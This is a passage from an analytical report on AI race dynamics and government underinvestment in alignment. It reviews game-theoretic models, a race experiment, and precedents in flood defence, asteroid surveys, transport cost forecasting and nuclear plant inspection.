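| 1 | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | 29% | 52% |
| 5 | 58% | 84% |

The formula probably overstates the danger for AI. Governments read many of the same studies, so their errors are not independent. If all five made the same error, the chance would stay at 16%. Two is also a more realistic number of states than five, because only the United States and China are close to the most advanced systems. However, several companies in each country could also act.

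A careful state can correct for the curse. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, points out that it strikes only those who ignore what other people's restraint implies. In the post's model, everyone starts out thinking that an action is equally likely to be good or bad, and each gets a private signal that is right with probability p. Someone whose signal is favourable, and who learns that the other n − 1 people all had unfavourable ones, should put the probability that the action is good at:

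1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n − 2))

If five states each have signals that are 75% reliable, a state with a favourable signal would start out 75% confident. After it learns that the other four disagree, its confidence should fall below 4%.

States in a race usually can't see each other's signals, so each must consider that others may be holding back for the same reason. In this model, their best strategy without communicating is to act on a favourable signal only some of the time. With five states, this lowers the chance that at least one takes a harmful action from 76% to about 43%. Voting and following the majority would lower that chance to about 10%.

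*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites a study in which firms bidding in federal auctions allowed for the winner's curse impressively well. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people could do the necessary reasoning. A race makes that reasoning harder. A state that waits may lose the race, whereas a bidder who drops out of an auction loses nothing. The state also can't be sure whether a rival has held back out of caution or because its system isn't ready.

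Fear of a rival can overcome caution even in someone who understands the danger. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a chain reaction in uranium could produce an enormous explosion. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues what he had realised, which helped start the British atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

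The curse can also block an agreement to slow down. If a treaty needs the consent of all five states, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that at least one refuses is again 58%.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that acting alone has often turned out well. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them would probably have opposed the leak. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Society may also have been too deferential in the past, so that the unilateralist's curse offset that error. Neither explanation is very reassuring when a decision is irreversible.

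### What happened when people raced for money?

Most of the evidence on races comes from theory, but one experiment tested how people behave in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up people recruited online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. They recruited 471 people and included 338 in their main analysis.

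In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid more straight away:

| Choices in the round | Payment |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 1 point each |
| Both Unsafe | 2 points each |
| One of each | 2.4 points for Unsafe, 0.6 for Safe |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

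Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected people who liked risk in a separate gambling task to choose Unsafe more often, but found no link between the two.

The rules may help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Against a rival who played Safe for nine rounds, a single Unsafe choice turned a tie into a win. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carried only a 10% risk of a setback.

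Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing how people in the other two behaved. Players in this group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a statistically significant difference of about 8 points. But they took part later, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer significant after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics. At most, people responded weakly to a very large change in the danger.

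The main findings come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns after their predictions have failed, so they are more likely to be due to chance. The strongest finding was that players tended to choose Unsafe right after their rival did. A rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds that a player would choose Unsafe by about 1.8 to 2.4, depending on the statistical model, which would raise a 50% chance to between 64% and 71%.

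Some of this apparent copying may reflect lasting differences between pairs rather than reactions to the rival. A separate analysis allowed each pair to have its own general level of Unsafe play. In that analysis, among players who had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds of choosing Unsafe next by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but only if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). A losing state might similarly gamble because caution would guarantee its defeat.

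Fernández Domingos and Han also had no comparison group without a rival, so they couldn't measure how much competition increased risk-taking. Their players were not officials, had only a few pounds at stake and made every decision alone, without advisers or voters. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm both sides, including the careful one.

The players also knew exactly how much each Unsafe choice added to their risk, and they could see that risk on their screens after every round. They still chose Unsafe more than half the time, so their behaviour didn't depend on underestimating the danger. A government in a real race wouldn't have such exact figures, which would leave more room for wishful thinking.

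## Would a government without these biases race anyway?

Leaders might judge the danger of AI correctly and still cut safety, as the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment did. A state that holds back could lose the race and remain in danger, because a catastrophe caused by its rival's AI would harm both countries. If that is why governments neglect alignment, they do so under competitive pressure rather than because they misjudge the risk.

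Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, imagine American officials who are about to build superintelligence and believe it has a 10% chance of escaping control. They also believe there is a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back. They consider Chinese superintelligence as bad as a loss of control, even if China controls it perfectly. A government that cares above all about its own survival would build the system, because 10% is less than 20%.

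The result depends on treating foreign domination as equal to a catastrophe that might kill everyone. If a Chinese system would also have a 10% chance of escaping, building first is safer only when domination is at least 44% as bad as losing control. The example leaves out any gains from winning, which would lower that figure.

### Teams that know the risk

The best-known model of such a race is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

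- Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety costs speed.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

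Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But each of the n teams already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut only adds risk, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). With five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, every team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. All five teams know this, and none can do better by changing only its own safety level.

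For µ = 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous, because a team that is unlikely to win has little to lose by cutting safety. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak team will win.

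Knowing the teams' capabilities also adds danger. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team can work out how much safety it can maintain without being overtaken, and in a close race that is very little. A team without this information can't cut its precautions so precisely.

Later models qualify this. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), find that information about rivals has two opposing effects, one of which is that states compete less when they discover they are far apart. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reports that publishing capabilities reduces risk except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so Washington and Beijing may never know exactly who is ahead.

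Officials' errors could still affect the risk in this model by changing the value of e they act on. When e is 0.5, a disaster is twice as bad for a team as a defeat, and the risk of disaster with five uninformed teams is 20%. If the teams wrongly thought defeat was as bad as disaster, they would behave as if e were 1, and the risk would be 60%.

### When the catastrophe cancels out

The finance researcher David Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π its system is aligned and it wins a prize worth V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the two choices are worth:

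deploying first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

waiting = −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when the state compares them. The state deploys whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose the prize is worth 50, deployment costs 9, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs 1,000. Deploying first is worth 45 − 100 − 9 = −64. Waiting carries the same risk of catastrophe and is worth −100. The state expects to lose either way, but it deploys because it expects to lose less. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the values would be −964 and −1,000, and deploying would still be better by 36.

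A state with no rival would deploy only if the prize were worth at least 121, but a state with a rival deploys once the prize is worth 10. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe enlarges this region because it raises only the upper limit.

Even the probability of catastrophe has little influence on the state's decision. It matters only because the state wins no prize if its system fails. In this example, the state would deploy unless it thought the chance of catastrophe was above 82%. If an agency reported a 1% risk when the true risk was 10%, the error would be serious, but the state would deploy either way.

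All of this assumes that if one state waits, the other will certainly deploy an equally dangerous system. If the rival would instead deploy with probability q, waiting is worth −100 × q. When q is 50%, that is −50, which is better than −64, so the state waits. It deploys only if it thinks q is above 64%, or above 96% if D is 10,000. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters again once the rival's choice is uncertain. Tan notes that nuclear deterrence works for a similar reason, because a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive.

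Tan defends the assumption by saying the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is a given. That may be true in the last weeks before deployment, but it is harder to defend for decisions governments are making now, since Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. But they argue that governments can't be certain of this, and that by racing they make the opponent more likely to race.

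The two systems may also differ in risk. In Tan's model, the motive for "benevolent preemption" is worth D times that difference. If officials put their own system's risk at 10% and the rival's at 15%, the motive adds 50 to the case for deploying. But if the difference exists only because an agency was too optimistic about its own project, correcting the error removes the 50. If the state's own system is the riskier one, at 15% against 10%, the state should wait.

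Tan also considers what would happen if each state could monitor the other. A state that knew its rival was years from deployment could take its time. Near the end of the race, however, a state that was behind could learn from monitoring that it was about to lose, and deploy an unsafe system in response.

### When would a state pause?

In Roussel and colleagues' model, unlike Tan's, the harm from losing control can stop a race. Two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses is slower but has no chance of causing one. Winning safely is worth 1, and C is the harm from losing control on the same scale, so C = 3 means a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

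The following values come from the model's formulas for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (σ = 0.1):

| C | Rival pauses: pause | Rival pauses: race | Rival races: pause | Rival races: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

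Racing against a rival that has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If C is 1, racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1) = 0.57, which is more than the 0.50 from pausing, so the state races. If C is 3, racing is worth only 0.33, so the state pauses. The switch from racing to pausing happens at C = 1.59. If the rival is racing, the state keeps racing until C reaches 8.86, because pausing would make the rival likely to win and remove only a small part of the danger.

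An optimistic agency could reverse the decision. Suppose C is 3 but the agency reports that racing carries a 7.5% risk instead of 15%. Racing against a paused rival then appears to be worth 0.57, and the state races when it should pause.

Roussel and colleagues identify four possible outcomes, which they call worlds. In "Preemption" both states race. In "Trust" both will pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both will race. In "Subversion" the leader pauses while the state behind it races. In "Safe Harmony" both pause. The outcome depends on C and on the gap in capability. Here the lead is 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gives up by pausing:

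| C | Equal states | One state clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 3 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

A clear leader has less reason to race, since it has a 62% chance of winning even if it pauses and its rival doesn't. The trailing state has only a 12% chance if both pause, but can raise that to 38% by racing while the leader pauses.

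The size of the prize also matters. If the loser could still expect 30% of the benefit of a safe win, equally matched states would be willing to pause together once C exceeded 0.81, rather than 1.59.

Two of the model's assumptions favor caution. First, one of the two states still builds superintelligence under a "pause", and does so with no risk. Second, the 15% risk from racing is high. If racing carried a 1% risk and gave the same speed advantage, a catastrophe would have to be about 38 times as bad as a safe win is good before a state would join its rival in pausing. Human extinction might well be that bad, but a damaged power grid wouldn't be.

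Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising. They cite President Biden's order on AI safety, the creation of national safety institutes, and the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew over 30,000 signatures. President Trump has since revoked Biden's order, so governments' concern can also fall.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Supporters of racing often describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, works out when this is true. In its model, each country develops AI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either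 accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that A is 100, B is 20, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. Accelerating then gains 0.2 × 80 = 16. If c is 10, each country should accelerate whatever the other does, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, neither country gains by accelerating while the other keeps to a normal pace. But if the biases led officials to see only half of c, they would put it at 15, just below the gain of 16, and wrongly believe they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

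But if the rival has already accelerated, the country loses c whether or not it accelerates too, so accelerating still gains it 16. The catastrophe cancels out, as in Tan's model. This again results from one assumption, that a second country's acceleration adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. If the second acceleration added 20 to the expected loss from catastrophe, the country would do better to keep to the normal pace.

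They also studied a race with many rounds, in which countries earn something from ordinary AI progress until one of them reaches artificial general intelligence. Cooperation is easier when that moment seems far away. With c at 10, accelerating has a net benefit of 6 in the round when the race ends. If each round has a 10% chance of being that round, a normal pace has to earn only 0.67 more per round than acceleration to offset this benefit. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 6 more. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study, Root (2026) adds existential risks that accumulate over time and concludes that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

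*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, gives a simpler test. When its rival won't build superintelligence, a state gains by building it alone only if the chance of losing control is below 1 / (1 + k), where k is how many times worse a catastrophe is than winning is good. For k = 9 the limit is 10%, and for k = 99 it is 1%. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect this limit, because a state can't lose to a rival that isn't building superintelligence. That harm matters only if the state doubts that its rival will keep its promise not to build.

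### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

The usual reasons for racing are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts these reasons should also expect a race to be disastrous. A rival that knew it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this by letting the rival keep up, for example by allowing it to steal the research, but then it would have no lead.

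A decisive advantage also requires AI to improve so fast that nobody else can catch up. Progress that fast leaves very little time to learn how to control the system, and a system able to defeat the world's armies would be the worst one to lose control of. Even if the United States kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over China, and they could use it to end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

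Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if it is confident that the other will also hold back. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it should get 2 and the other 0, but the published table swaps these two numbers, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did.

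Katzke and Futerman's argument works only against people who expect AI to give a decisive advantage. A government that wanted faster economic growth could reject that premise and keep accelerating. Even if rival governments preferred restraint, it might not last. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any arms-control agreement would be extremely unstable in a close race, because a state that broke it could gain a permanent lead within months. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would be hard to hide because it would need so much computing power and electricity. Neither side of this debate has a precedent that closely resembles AI.

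### When would correcting the biases help?

The models differ mainly over Δp in the formula for the private value of alignment, V = Δp × L. If a rival is certain to deploy an equally dangerous system, a state can't reduce the risk by waiting. Δp is then zero for that decision, and so is V, however large the loss L would be. Better forecasts or a longer political horizon wouldn't make the state wait. If the rival might hold back, Δp is positive, and officials who underestimate the danger could start a race that officials who judged it accurately would have avoided.

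Correcting one government may not be enough. Suppose the United States and China are equal states in Roussel and colleagues' model, and both think C is 1 when it is 3. If only the United States learns the true value, China keeps racing, and the best American response is still to race. Both governments have to correct their estimates, and each has to know that the other has.

A state with a clear lead can do more by itself. With a lead of 0.2 and C at 3, it should pause even if its rival races. Pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, because the safer state is then more likely to win. An error in the leading state's estimate therefore matters more than the same error in the trailing state's.

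Correcting the biases would also improve safety work that takes no extra time. In the example from Tan's model, a state about to deploy would gain 10.5 by cutting its own risk from 10% to 9% without delaying deployment, because it would be more likely both to win the prize of 50 and to avoid the loss of 1,000. Officials who put the loss at only 100 would value the same improvement at 1.5. Even a state that would do worse by waiting could therefore spend far too little on alignment.

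### Telling a trap from a mistake

Spending on cheap safety work is probably the best available evidence of whether governments race because they underestimate the danger or because they feel forced to. A government that saw the danger clearly but felt forced to race would still pay for tests and secure laboratories that didn't slow it down. The American testing centre's budget is $10 million, and doubling it would delay nobody, so the pressure to race is a poor explanation for keeping it that small. The small budget doesn't prove that officials underestimate the risk, because they may not know what more money would achieve.

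If fear of losing is what keeps a government from being cautious, it should become more cautious as its lead grows. President Trump has said that the United States is well ahead, and his administration has loosened controls on chip exports, yet he still opposes binding rules. That looks more like a low estimate of the danger than a response to competitive pressure, unless he is privately less confident about the lead than he sounds.

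A government's attitude to a joint slowdown is also evidence of why it races. In a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, both states would welcome an agreement that each could verify and enforce. A state that refused one would have to think the danger small or expect to win. In September 2026, China rejected American calls to slow down, but this is weak evidence that it held either belief, because nobody had offered it such an agreement.

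Private assessments would be more informative than any of these. Officials in a trap would describe the danger as serious and say their rival left them no choice. The state-linked Chinese think tank instead ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger was unlikely in the near term. Similar documents from inside the American and Chinese governments could show whether their leaders share this view, and especially how likely they think the other side would be to stop if their own side did.

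## What has made governments prepare for rare disasters in other fields?

Some governments have prepared well for disasters that are easy to ignore. The Dutch build sea dykes to withstand storms expected once in 10,000 years, and NASA has found nearly all the asteroids large enough to disrupt the global climate. In each of the cases below, governments had to overcome one of the biases that may affect decisions about AI.

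| Field | Bias | What countered it | Did a disaster come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch flood defence | Judging danger by remembered floods; preferring quick benefits | Legal standards set as yearly probabilities; a separate fund | Yes for the standards, no for the fund |
| Asteroids | No example comes to mind | A survey target set by Congress | No |
| British transport projects | Optimism and misrepresentation by sponsors | Additions to budgets based on past projects | No, but a long record of overruns |
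| American nuclear plants | Treating a good record as proof of safety | Inspections by staff from other companies | Yes |
| Flood insurance | Rounding a small risk down to zero | Stating the risk over 25 years | No |

### Dykes built for the last flood

On February 1, 1953, a storm surge broke Dutch sea dykes in 67 places. It flooded about 2,000 square kilometres and killed 1,836 people, according to the official Dutch handbook, the Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2016). The mathematician David van Dantzig explained in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956) that until a few decades before the disaster, engineers had built each dyke to withstand the highest flood recorded there. But a later flood could be higher than any on record.

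A better way to estimate flood risk existed before the 1953 flood. In 1939, the Dutch engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder used fifty years of tide records to show that the chance of a flood falls at a steady rate as its height increases. This let engineers estimate the chance of floods higher than any they had seen. A government committee appointed in 1940 agreed that there was no practical upper limit to the height of a flood. The government didn't base national policy on Wemelsfelder's method until after the 1953 flood, and the German invasion of 1940 explains some of that delay. Within weeks of the flood, the government appointed a group of experts, the Delta Commission.

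### How high should a dyke be?

Van Dantzig worked out the best height for the commission. A higher dyke costs more but floods less often, so it is worth building up to the point where one more centimetre costs as much as the damage it can be expected to prevent. TU Delft's *Optimization Example* gives a simplified version, in which the best yearly probability of flooding is:

P = I × B × r / D

I is the cost of raising the dyke by a metre, and D is the damage that a flood would do. The discount rate r is the interest rate minus the rate at which the country's wealth grows. B measures how slowly floods become rarer as their height increases.

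The formula comes from comparing the cost and benefit of raising the dyke by a small height x. The work costs I × x. It cuts the yearly probability of a flood by a fraction x/B, which saves P × D × x/B a year on average. All future savings are worth that amount divided by r. The cost equals the benefit when P = I × B × r / D.

For the province of South Holland, the commission put I at 40.1 million guilders, B at 0.33 metres, r at 1.5% and D at 24.2 billion guilders. The best flood probability was therefore about 8 in a million per year, or one flood in 125,000 years, which required dykes 5.83 metres high. Van Dantzig put the existing height at 4.25 metres. By the commission's figures, raising the dykes to 5.83 metres would cost about 173 million guilders, including the fixed cost of starting work, and would prevent expected losses worth about 1.55 billion.

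Several inputs to Van Dantzig's calculation of the best dyke height were little better than guesses. Nobody knew how fast the land would sink relative to the sea, or what interest rates would be over the following centuries. But doubling the estimate of damage raised the best height by only 23 centimetres, which cost another 9 million guilders, because every extra 23 centimetres halved the probability of a flood. Van Dantzig also tried the most pessimistic reasonable value for every doubtful input at once. That gave a height of 6.73 metres, though he thought about 6 metres would be safe enough.

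He found it harder to value human life. He considered doubling the figure for material losses to account for deaths, which for the 1953 flood would have meant roughly a million guilders per life. He thought that was far more than anyone would accept as a general rule, but using any acceptable figure would hardly change the height of the dykes. He concluded that the responsible authorities had to make the choice, because neither mathematics nor economics could settle it.

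### A probability written into law

Politicians settled on a weaker standard than the calculation supported. The dykes of South Holland had to withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years. By the same formula, that level is about 5 metres, which is 83 centimetres below the best height. But engineers expected a dyke built to this standard to fail less often than once in 10,000 years.

A legal standard lets officials judge a dyke by something other than the absence of recent floods. According to the Expertise Network for Flood Protection, the bodies in charge of the main dykes must report at least every twelve years on whether the dykes meet the standard. If a dyke fails, the responsible body must propose improvements, and parliament sees the results.

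But for decades the standards covered only the height of the water, and a dyke can also collapse because water has weakened the soil in or under it. In the 2000s and 2010s, engineers found that many river dykes met the standard for a water level expected once in 1,250 years but still had about a 1-in-100 chance of failing each year.

Since 2017, Dutch law has set limits on the probability of flooding itself. STOWA, the research foundation of the Dutch water authorities, lists six classes of standard, from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000 per year. The strictest apply where a flood would do the most harm. By 2050, nobody living behind a dyke should face more than a 1-in-100,000 yearly risk of dying in a flood.

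The standards must also tighten as the country gets richer. Van Dantzig's solution returned the dykes to the same flood probability after each round of work. CPB's *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009), a paper from the Dutch government's economic research bureau, explains that the government should instead keep the expected yearly loss within fixed limits. If the property behind a dyke doubles in value, the flood probability should fall by about half.

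Even with these calculations available, spending on river dykes followed a scare. In 1995, officials evacuated 250,000 people because they couldn't guarantee that the dykes would hold. The dykes held, and the government began a large programme to strengthen them.

### Money for floods that haven't happened

The Netherlands created its protected fund for flood defence without a new disaster. In 2007 the government appointed a second Delta Committee to plan for climate change. The committee's report, *Working together with water* (2008), observes that the public took protection for granted and did not consider it urgent. Two of its warnings concern short political horizons and diffuse accountability: flood defences with distant benefits compete for money with projects that bring visible results soon, and so many public bodies shared responsibility that perhaps none would accept it in the end.

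The committee proposed a remedy for each. A Delta Fund would keep money for flood protection and fresh water "at arm's length" from the rest of the national budget. One minister would have final responsibility, and a single official, now called the Delta Commissioner, would coordinate the work. A law would establish the fund and require a programme of works, so that a later government couldn't quietly abandon either. The committee expected its plan to cost an extra €1.2 billion to €1.6 billion a year until 2050.

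The Delta Fund began operating in 2013, and the Delta Programme's *What is the advantage of setting up a Delta Fund* says it removed the need to compete for money. The fund will contain an average of more than €1.25 billion a year until 2037, according to the Delta Programme's *What is set down in the Delta Act*. Nearly half of that goes on maintenance and overheads.

The fund only partly protects the money. Budget papers published by Rijksfinanciën, the government's public finance site, show that the finance ministry has withheld the fund's adjustment for rising prices and moved about €225 million between years. The Delta Programme's *Choosing, sharing and adapting* estimates that the planned measures will cost about €38 billion between 2015 and 2050, but the budget is about €29 billion.

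Progress on the dykes has been slow too. Most of the main defences don't yet meet the 2017 standards, according to the Delta Programme. About 2,000 kilometres of dyke may need work by 2050, and the authorities have upgraded or declared safe only 219 kilometres since 2014. They plan another 887 kilometres by 2036, which would leave almost half for the fourteen years after that.

Every six years, a review forces the Dutch government to reconsider its plans for flood defence, fresh water and adapting to the climate, even if nothing has gone wrong. The Netherlands now spends just over €11 billion a year on these, about 1% of GDP. When the Delta Commissioner, Co Verdaas, presented the review in September 2026, he called for at least 2%, as DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reports. Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend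 veranderen* (2026) concludes that the country cannot stay on its present course, because the climate is changing faster than experts had foreseen. This review, however, also followed a summer of severe drought.

The Netherlands now has much higher dykes than in 1953, and the Delta Commission's plan shortened the coastline by about 700 kilometres by closing off several inlets. These changes are better evidence that the defences work than the long run of years without another flood like that of 1953, which is only weak evidence.

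### Counting asteroids

No asteroid is known for certain to have killed large numbers of people in recorded history. An asteroid a kilometre wide, which could damage harvests around the world, hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years. Even so, after pressure from Congress, NASA set a goal in 1998 of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least that wide within ten years. It met the goal slightly late, by about 2011.

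In 2005, Congress gave NASA a legal deadline of the end of 2020 to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide, which are large enough to devastate a region. NASA had found only about 40% by the deadline and was still short of half in 2025. In *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, attributed the problem to a lack of new money, which presidents had not requested and Congress had not provided. The programme's budget rose from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014, and a space telescope designed to complete most of the survey is due for launch in 2027.

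Congress had a vivid example of an impact in July 1994, when fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth. That same month, the House science committee asked NASA for a plan to find the large objects near Earth. In February 2013, an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and broken glass injured more than a thousand people. The explosion may have helped NASA's budget for the search, but that budget had already begun to rise sharply in 2012.

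The survey also avoided several of the usual obstacles to prevention. It was cheap and threatened no industry. Astronomers could also report progress every year, because once they have worked out an asteroid's orbit, they can usually rule out a collision for the next century. In most other fields, officials can't count the disasters they have prevented.

NASA has also tested a way to deflect an asteroid. On September 26, 2022, its DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that was no threat to Earth. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit around a larger asteroid, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 33 minutes. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds. The mission cost about $325 million and showed that a spacecraft can push an asteroid of this kind off course, but a real deflection would probably need years of warning, which depends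 on finishing the survey.

### Adding a third to the estimate

British governments have used records of past projects to correct optimistic budgets. A 2002 review of 50 large public projects by the consultants Mott MacDonald found that planners regularly underestimated costs and delays. The Treasury responded in 2003 by telling departments to adjust their estimates using evidence from similar projects. The Department for Transport then hired Bent Flyvbjerg to calculate how much to add to its estimates.

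His method is called reference class forecasting. Planners first collect a group of similar finished projects, then see how far each one exceeded its budget. Finally they add enough to the new estimate to bring the risk of an overrun down to a level they can accept. Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, recommended these additions, or "uplifts":

| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
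|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Railways | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |

Planners who think a road will cost £100 million should budget £115 million if they can accept a 50% chance of an overrun, or £132 million if they can accept only a 20% chance. The correction works whether the planners are sincerely optimistic or lying, because it is based on other people's projects.

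A determined sponsor can still get around the guidance. Officials planning Edinburgh's first modern tram line had it when they told decision-makers in 2005 that they were more than 95% certain to stay within the available funding. In *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018) concluded that other data available to the planners implied a 20% chance of exceeding that funding. The line cost 52% more than its budget, after adjusting for inflation. Planners can justify a smaller uplift by claiming to have reduced the risks, and nobody can test that claim before construction starts.

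The city used the method more carefully when it extended the line. The University of Oxford's *Improving Megaproject Performance through Better Decision Making* describes how Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier compared the extension with 89 finished light rail projects. The council had added 26% for risk to a base estimate of £164.1 million, for a total of £207.3 million. Based on those projects, that budget would have had a 39% chance of an overrun. Reducing the chance to 20% would have required £257.6 million.

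The council went ahead after making plans to cover the higher cost. The extension opened in 2023 within the original £207.3 million. That outcome is consistent with the forecast, which gave the original budget a 61% chance of being enough, but it can't show that the method was right.

Cost forecasting went worse for High Speed 2, a railway between London and Birmingham. In 2020 the government used a comparison with 526 projects to help set a cost range of £35 billion to £45 billion in 2019 prices. By January 2024, the company building the line expected it to cost £49 billion to £57 billion in the same prices. Even a comparison with that many projects didn't give a high enough upper limit for such an unusual one.

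The most favourable evidence comes from Jung Eun Park's 2021 study of British transport projects, which reported that average cost overruns fell from 38% to 5% after the government adopted the method. Part of that fall is automatic, because the method adds an uplift to the original estimate. A road estimated at £100 million that ends up costing £120 million is 20% over its original budget, but £12 million under a budget with a 32% uplift. The uplift makes budgets more realistic without necessarily making planners better at estimating or construction cheaper.

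The method costs very little to use, but Flyvbjerg warned in his guidance that a larger budget could weaken cost control if managers felt free to spend it. He recommended independent checks and making local authorities pay part of any overrun. Flyvbjerg and Budzier have produced much of the evidence for the method, and Oxford wrote its account to demonstrate the value of its own research.

### Nuclear companies that inspect one another

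After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, a presidential commission criticised the industry's conviction that its plants were already safe enough. That December, the American companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5.

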